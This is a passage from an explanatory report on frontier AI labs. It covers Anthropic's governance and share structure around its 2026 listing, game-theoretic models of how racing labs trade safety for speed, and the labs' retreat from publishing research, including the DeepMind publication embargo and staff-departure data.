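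Much also depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic says it wants five, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was an early trustee but has since left. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be good at spotting conflicts of interest, but they would need technical advice to challenge the company's safety tests.

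The board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### The five classes of Anthropic shares

In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic set out five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi describe them:

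| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share, 49.9% of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of ordinary votes in a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |
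| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

The founders' single share keeps its 50.1% however many new Class A shares the company issues. That is enough to decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, would need only two of the other founders to agree with them.

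This arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with roughly a third up for election each year, which would make a takeover slow even without the founders. Most large US companies have switched to electing every director annually so that shareholders can hold them to account.

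### Who can overrule the trust

While Anthropic was private, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, cited this rule as a reason to doubt that the trust mattered. Anthropic had not published how large the majority had to be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported the thresholds from the company's legal papers and described them as slightly reassuring, but kept the same basic concerns.

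Fried and Reiter, by contrast, call the rule a "kill switch" and think it is the main reason Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to have a damaging crisis. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will probably back down before a dispute gets that far. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the same pressure makes trustees less likely to insist on an expensive delay.

Since the listing, the people best placed to overrule the trust have been the founders and employees, who can do so together, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. The employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more influence to people who have given up some personal gain. Outside investors have less than half of the ordinary votes and no longer seem able to remove the trust by themselves.

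If that reading is right, Anthropic has given its managers and staff a legal version of the power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 when they threatened to quit. The trustees might stop a chief executive who had lost the support of his colleagues. They probably couldn't stop a united company from going too fast, which is when an outside check would be most useful. The columnist Michael Hiltzik wrote in the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had stopped caring about safety.

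### What Anthropic told investors about costly safety decisions

Anthropic warned investors that the people in charge might put its public purpose ahead of shareholders' returns. According to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company's control structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of the shares. The company might delay or abandon business opportunities for its mission. It also told buyers of Class A shares that they could not change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

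These statements make a safety delay easier to defend in court, because a shareholder who sued over lost profits would have bought the shares after reading the warning. They don't require Anthropic to delay, and its directors have a lot of freedom to balance profit against the public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public can't sue if they think Anthropic is neglecting humanity's interests.

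In the risk section of its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that AI might one day help to build new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. John Coffee, a specialist in securities law, told Hindustan Times that approved disclosures would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck.

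The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic will accept large losses for safety. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices. It had a commercial reason to do so. Axios had suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value its shares less.

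### The listing of 19 November 2026

Investors do not seem to have been deterred. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The company sold 956 million shares for about $79 billion, and the founders sold another 23 million for $1.9 billion. A private sale of $26 billion in shares to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The shares ended their first day at $97.17.

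Anthropic raised this money without giving the buyers control. The founders held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their stake was roughly 9% of the company at the listing price and carries a majority of the ordinary votes. Amodei said at the opening bell that the listing put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

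The founders' finances still depend on the share price. Each has a stake worth about $20 billion at $83 a share and has pledged to give away 80% of it. If a delay cut the price by 10%, each founder would have about $400 million less to keep and $1.6 billion less to donate. The pledge reduces the personal temptation but doesn't remove the wish for a higher price, especially in a founder who believes the donations will do a lot of good.

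Large partners can have influence without votes. Sales through big technology companies brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and some of the same companies supply its computing power, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft could constrain it or compete with it. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and owns the rival lab DeepMind. If Anthropic slowed down, Google might lose income as a supplier but gain customers as a competitor.

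### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic justifies founder control by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". With a majority of votes, they can prevent an impatient shareholder from replacing the board to force a release. Power also rests with a group of seven who had stayed together for more than five years, whereas SpaceX's listing left it mainly with Elon Musk. Gioino reports that Fried, who is generally sceptical of such structures, considers Anthropic's better than OpenAI's but added that nobody had tested it yet. Fried was speaking in June, before Anthropic published the final voting rules, and one thing he liked was that investors could remove the trust.

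Critics object to giving a few people so much power with so little outside control. Just before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of accumulating power in the name of the greater good. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts. The Center also argues that Anthropic's leaders are close to being the only funders of AI safety work, so researchers who depend on their money may hesitate to criticise the company. If so, the founders' charitable pledges could weaken another outside check. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in its prospectus, where it warned that AI could concentrate power in ways that harm society.

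Founder control protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry, but it doesn't help if the founders themselves want to hurry. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders. Similarly, Brin, whose votes help shield Alphabet from its shareholders, wanted Google to win the race to human-level AI. In a February 2025 memo reported by The New York Times, he told the staff working on Google's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot of productivity.

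A stronger trust would help with this, particularly if the founders and employees could not overrule it. But even a trust that always made the right decision would control only one lab. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians will probably do society little good unless they are common across the industry, because less careful rivals will rush to take the business that careful companies give up.

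## Why rivals may cut safety and share less: the formal models

Fried and Reiter's worry about less careful rivals is an old one. Since at least 2013, researchers have studied it with simple mathematical models in which each lab does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing. The inputs are mostly guesses, so the models can't predict how much safety work a real lab will give up. They are more useful for working out which conditions make a race dangerous, though their results on openness differ.

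### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

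A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect

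s × (1 − e)

because the leader avoids disaster with probability s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the whole lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be slightly below s − Δ. Success is worth 1 to the winner, so the follower can then expect almost

s − Δ

The follower does better by undercutting when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore set s no higher than Δ/e, or choose full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

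With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and e of 0.6, the leader can raise s only to 0.5 before the follower gains by undercutting it. At that level, the follower expects 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. If the leader chose s = 0.8, the follower would expect 0.32 from losing and almost 0.5 from undercutting, so it would cut its precautions and win. The leader therefore stays at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time, although both teams regard disaster as the worst possible result. If e falls to 0.3, Δ/e is 1 and the leader can take every precaution.

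The size of the lead matters as much as e does. Halving the lead to 0.15 in the first case would reduce the leader's safety to 0.25. This complicates Anthropic's case for being at the frontier, because a careful lab that almost catches up with the leader reduces the precautions the leader can take without losing the race, unless the careful lab is willing to lose.

### More teams and more information

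Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters a lot compared with skimping on precautions. With e = 0.6 and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 17% | 67% |
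| Only its own capability | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 72% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. It can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak, so at µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.4% to 2.4%.

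More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, because a team that cuts its precautions slightly is then unlikely to change who wins. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a much stronger reason to cut them. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, there is no risk if the teams know no one's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both know both. When losing matters less to the teams, as in the table, it can be safer for them to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

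AI labs can't go back to knowing nothing about each other's capabilities, because anyone can test a rival's model once it is on sale. They can still hide how capable their unreleased models are, so the practical question is whether they should.

### What publishing does to a lead

In 2017, when most leading developers still published much of their research, Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing algorithms and code would make the final stages of the race closer. If all teams have the same methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More teams could then build something near the best available AI, and the leader would have less time before others caught up.

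He was particularly worried about two kinds of precaution. Some safety work may be possible only after the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months and a rival is three months behind, a lab that does it loses the lead. Other precautions may make the AI less useful. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a lab in a close race could hardly use it without falling behind. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

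This argument depends on how many groups could use the published methods. Large training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so publication would probably create fewer new frontier competitors than Bostrom feared, but it would still narrow the gaps between existing ones.

Spillovers also give labs a selfish reason to publish less, but publishing has commercial benefits too. Bostrom points out that openness helps with hiring, because researchers like to build a reputation, and that copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even after publishing. A company can also give away software to sell something that goes with it, such as technical support. Competition therefore leads to secrecy only when a lab would lose more by helping its rivals than it would gain from these benefits.

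### If there is more than one winner

In the 2013 model, the first team to finish wins everything. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, doubted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI would work like this. They noted that companies entering a market later often do better than the first, because they can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may also have no finish line, with companies continually trying to stay ahead of each other. They thought companies would still face pressure to cut safety if being first brought a moderate advantage and the leading companies were close together.

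A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), shows how much the size of that advantage matters. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its compute for safety and chooses how much to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the main commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it; a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins it 55% of the time.

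| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, contest half as sensitive to arriving early | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
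| One common rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference between the first and last rows by working out how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Suppose we measure accumulated danger in points, with 139 points equal to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule common to all the labs, they would accept another month if it removed 0.25 points, which makes up for getting their money later. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Of the additional 8 points, 0.5 are there because each lab considers only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the contest with its rivals.

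These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose a contest strong enough to make them do it. The model therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be for labs to race this hard, not whether they do. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race, so four or five of them can spend 95% of their compute on research and the other 5% on safety, with nothing left to sell. A real lab that did this would soon struggle to pay for its chips.

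The amount of money at stake can affect safety as well as speed. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in every area). Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. A firm might do this because it expects its rivals to expose it to the danger anyway. Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

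### Safety work that helps to sell the product

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a team down. But some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also improves the product, so a lab would do it even in a fierce race. The model applies to precautions that take time or reduce performance, such as testing for longer or not releasing an AI system that is good at hacking.

Requiring every lab to do more safety work reduces risk by less if the labs can still choose their speed. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, which cancels some of the benefit. That would leave no compute for serving customers, so real labs would probably increase capability research by less.

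Customers who value safety would change the race more directly, because a careful lab could earn money from its precautions. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive for drug companies. AI buyers have more trouble judging what they buy, and many of the people an AI system could harm never chose to use it. Waiting for accidents to reveal which products are dangerous is a poor approach if an accident could do irreversible harm.

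Voluntary measures may not make up for this. Several leading developers have adopted some, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well they work in the long term.

### Rivals who deal with each other for years

The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once. Real labs can see what their rivals do and change their plans. Askell and colleagues use a simple game to explain when companies might choose to be careful together. With some invented numbers, suppose a company gets:

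- 3 if both companies are careful
- 4 if only its rival is careful
- 1 if neither is careful
- 0 if it is careful and its rival isn't

Being careless gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Now suppose fines or lost customers reduce the payoff for being the only careless company from 4 to 2. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p for being careful and 2p + (1 − p) for being careless, so being careful is better when p is above one half. If something also raises the payoff for being the only careful company from 0 to 0.5, being careful is better when p is above one third.

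Companies can therefore make cooperation easier by changing the payoffs or giving each other reasons for trust. They can still compete over products while agreeing on a minimum level of safety. Askell and colleagues think that one-off games overstate the difficulty of cooperation, since a company that expects to deal with its rival again has a reputation to protect. But if AI progress became extremely fast, there might be no later round in which to punish a company that cheated.

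Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold each other back without government help. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety improves at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

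They summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as it really is. What happens depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to stop the firms racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either both race or both keep to the speed of safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable and all-out racing isn't.

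In their example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would do better if they slowed down together. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, but it requires firms to recognise how dangerous racing is. Safety also improves by itself in this model, so a firm can't make things worse by neglecting safety research. If safety is far behind at the start, the firms keep racing even under the strategy that is supposed to produce restraint.

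A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that the company that is behind is more likely to cut safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title states its main finding, tested whether people respond mostly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. If the rival is safe, a company earns 2.4 for an unsafe choice and 1.0 for a safe one. If the rival is unsafe, it earns 2.0 for an unsafe choice and 0.6 for a safe one. Each unsafe choice also increases the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

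In this game, a careless company endangers only itself. The game therefore fits the risk of a ruinous product failure better than it fits a race in which one lab's mistake could also kill its rivals' customers.

### Which kinds of openness the models count against

The models' main case against openness is that sharing methods, code and weights helps rivals catch up. But Bostrom thought that early publication might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. A lab could start open and become secretive later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

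Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for an extreme case. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so moving faster would bring no competitive reward. Each lab's progress would also move every other lab closer to the danger, so each would have to consider the whole danger when choosing its pace. The labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals.

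Both arguments can be right. Partial openness might even be the worst arrangement, since it reduces the leader's spare time but still lets a lab gain by being a few months ahead. A lab that starts publishing everything on its own gets the disadvantages of openness without the conditions that would make universal openness work. Similarly, Gan finds that one lab slowing down achieves much less than a common rule. Anthropic has used this argument to explain why it won't pause alone.

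The formal models differ most on whether labs should reveal how capable their unreleased systems are. In the 2013 model, revealing this can reduce safety, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can break an understanding to hold back without anyone noticing. Suppose a firm that prioritizes safety advances half as fast as one that races, and firms can hide new systems for six months. A firm that secretly races for those six months will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out, and the rival can't catch up. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the time before rivals find out.

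The second model seems closer to the frontier labs' situation, since they release AI systems several times a year and can respond to each other. But transparency helps only when the danger is in the middle range. If the firms think the danger is too low, they race even when they can all see what the others are doing.

Openness about safety techniques is much less disputed. Bostrom calls it "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be better at finding dangers than a team that has spent years building the system and wants to release it.

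He also generally favours openness about a lab's goals and how it is run. If other labs believe they would benefit from its success, they mind losing less, and e falls. Owning shares in each other can also lower e. Google has a stake in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic beat DeepMind.

Publishing test results, incidents and failed safeguards mostly helps people outside the race. It lets customers compare products and gives other labs evidence about whether a company is keeping its word, which Askell and colleagues consider important for trust. Publishing may reduce a lab's sales, but in these formal models, a lab has little reason to keep such information secret unless it would reveal how to build a more capable AI model or how far ahead an unreleased one is.

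## Publishing methods: what the labs stopped sharing

### What a published method costs its author

Suppose a lab spends $200 million on experiments and finds a way to train its models with a quarter less compute. On a $700 million training run, it saves $175 million. If the lab publishes the method, it still saves $175 million, but it loses its advantage over its rivals, who can now save as much on their own runs without paying for the experiments.

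How much a lab loses by publishing a method depends on its competition. A lab that sells nothing, or whose rivals are years behind, loses little. The loss also depends on how soon rivals would have found the method themselves. If another lab would have discovered it in four months, keeping it secret gives the first lab at most a four-month lead. Labs also have reason to hide failed experiments, since most research compute goes to experiments and a rival that knows which ones failed can skip them.

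Secrecy has its own drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check or improve a method they haven't seen, and a secretive lab finds it harder to hire people who want to publish. Research freedom helped DeepMind in its early years. One person told Sifted that the premise then was that "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money." In 2022 the lab produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford. A lab may take years to notice that good researchers have stopped applying, far longer than the few days it takes to notice a rival's better model.

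### Google and the transformer

The best-known spillover in AI came from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the transformer, a new design for language models. Many earlier models processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention, which compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. Chips can do these calculations in parallel, so training takes much less time. On English-to-German translation, the transformer beat the best previous result by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

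OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer (the T in GPT), a design Google published in 2017. Google had no chatbot business to protect then, so publishing the paper seemed to carry little commercial risk.

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper, later discussed the decision to publish it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was glad that the transformer had spread, and thought Google had probably needed to see what other companies did with it to understand the size of the opportunity. If so, Google benefited from publishing because its competitors tested the market for it.

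Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, added in the same interview that Google had an internal chatbot called Meena before ChatGPT came out, which staff used during the pandemic. Google held back its chatbots partly because they made factual mistakes and could say offensive things, and partly because it compared them with a search engine and underestimated their other uses. Publishing the transformer helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why Google failed to release a chatbot first.

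### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

About a year before GPT-2, OpenAI predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It acted on this in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario and Daniela Amodei, announced GPT-2 and said that OpenAI would not release the full model, the dataset or the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It did release a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

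Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions, using the time between them to look for misuse and let outside partners study the model. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the text written by three of the four versions:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
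| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low. Still, by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

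When OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release, it admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. By August it knew of five groups that had done so, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Other developers had released even larger models by November. The delay therefore gained OpenAI roughly six months at most, and the dangers it feared turned out to be modest for a model of that size.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 may have had more effect as an example. Some of the groups that reproduced the model also released their versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, mentions that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington took a similar approach with their model, GROVER.

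### Two decisions in early 2023

Publishing research became a greater competitive risk for Google after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three months later, Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. He had run his department rather like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported that under the new policy, researchers could publish only after Google had had a chance to use their findings in its products. Google already did this with some phone camera features. Dean told Patel that the company had put a new night photography technique into its phones before publishing a paper on it.

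OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives detailed exam results and includes a long system card, but it omits the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, and how OpenAI assembled the dataset and trained the model. The report briefly gives two reasons for these omissions, first "the competitive landscape" and then the safety risks of large models like GPT-4.

The part of the report on predicting performance shows how carefully OpenAI separated results from methods. Its researchers trained much smaller models and used them to predict how well GPT-4 would do, with the equation

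L = aCᵇ + c

where L measures the model's errors in predicting text, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI didn't publish the constants, and it scaled the compute axis of its graph so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see that the technique worked without learning how much compute GPT-4 used. With the real numbers, a rival could have made a much better estimate of what it would cost to catch up.

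Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. Around the same time, he told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because making very powerful AI available to everyone would be a bad idea.

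According to its chief scientist, OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4 mostly for commercial reasons. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a related suspicion among people who follow the industry, who noticed that the labs became secretive once their models were worth money.

### The embargo at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a stricter, more bureaucratic review process and delays of up to six months for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting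 out the Transformer paper for general use now".

The scientists also said that DeepMind had blocked some papers completely. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that these included work showing Google's models performing worse than competitors' and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind stopped some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities because it didn't want to seem hostile.

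DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field. ITdaily reported that DeepMind acknowledged the policy had changed. Hassabis later told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant the industry couldn't share some things as openly as before, which he called "a shame" but understandable.

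A six-month delay lets the researcher get credit eventually and gives DeepMind time to use the method before its competitors can. Since the leading labs release new models several times a year, the delay can span more than one release. In Gan's formal model, a publication delay gives a lab a head start of the same length, which restores part of the reward for racing.

The blocked papers are harder to justify. A study showing that Gemini does worse than a competitor's model gives rivals little help in building a better one, so DeepMind wasn't mainly protecting a method. Delaying a paper on a rival's security flaw can be reasonable, because the rival needs time to fix it, but a permanent ban keeps customers and other researchers from learning about it. If the scientists' account is right, DeepMind was also using rules about commercially valuable methods to suppress embarrassing findings.

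### What the Zeki data measures

ITdaily reports that some DeepMind researchers have left because they couldn't publish. One called being unable to publish a "career killer". The number of people affected is harder to establish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) discusses the most detailed figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff.

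Zeki divides the number of people who join a lab by the number who leave. At DeepMind this ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, so it is still hiring more researchers and engineers than it loses. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic, but these are annual figures and only roughly comparable with DeepMind's quarterly ones.

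The ratio also depends as much on hiring as on departures. If two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, but one hires 200 people and the other hires 1,500, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 15 to 1. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, compared with 27% at DeepMind, so the newer labs would have higher ratios even if nobody was unhappy at DeepMind.

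Zeki also found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months but only 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss. But if two people joined for every one who left, about 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind would then have more of these specialists, though they would make up a smaller share of its staff.

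Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies. It uses public information, which may miss some staff, and leaves out managers and executives. Other figures in the analysis do suggest that DeepMind has become less attractive. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company.

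### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter publication rules, as Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out, but they also coincided with many other changes. The comparison starts in the quarter when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and turned the combined lab towards products. Since then, rivals have offered researchers enormous pay, and the prospect of stock market listings has made shares in OpenAI and Anthropic especially attractive.

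The events of 2026 add further explanations. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff described burnout and frustration at falling behind. Google missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, and more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that the deal came up often in exit interviews, according to people familiar with them. In August Hassabis handed daily control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Sundar Pichai.

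The leavers' destinations also cast doubt on the idea that publication rules drove most of them out. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its training methods. People whose main complaint was secrecy would more likely have gone to universities or to labs that publish more. They might have accepted secrecy anywhere once DeepMind stopped offering an alternative, but then pay or model quality would have decided where they went.

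DeepMind's publication rules probably explain some departures, particularly among people who joined for long-term research, but the share is unknown. Comparing researchers whose papers DeepMind delayed or blocked with colleagues of similar seniority whose papers it approved would provide better evidence. If the first group left much more often, the rules would be a likely cause. Only Google has the records for that comparison.

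### What each lab still publishes

Companies still publish a lot of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry's share of papers has fallen by 14% since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also finds a decline at five large conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021, although company papers now better document what other researchers need to repeat the work. Both studies count papers across the whole industry, so they could miss a lab publishing as many papers as before but withholding the few that matter most.

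Dean's description of Google's policy suggests such a change. He told Patel that Google might not publish the techniques it considers "super critical". It puts others into products first and then decides whether to publish them in full or give only a "lightweight discussion". It publishes the rest openly. Under this policy, the number of papers Google publishes is a poor measure of how much it withholds.

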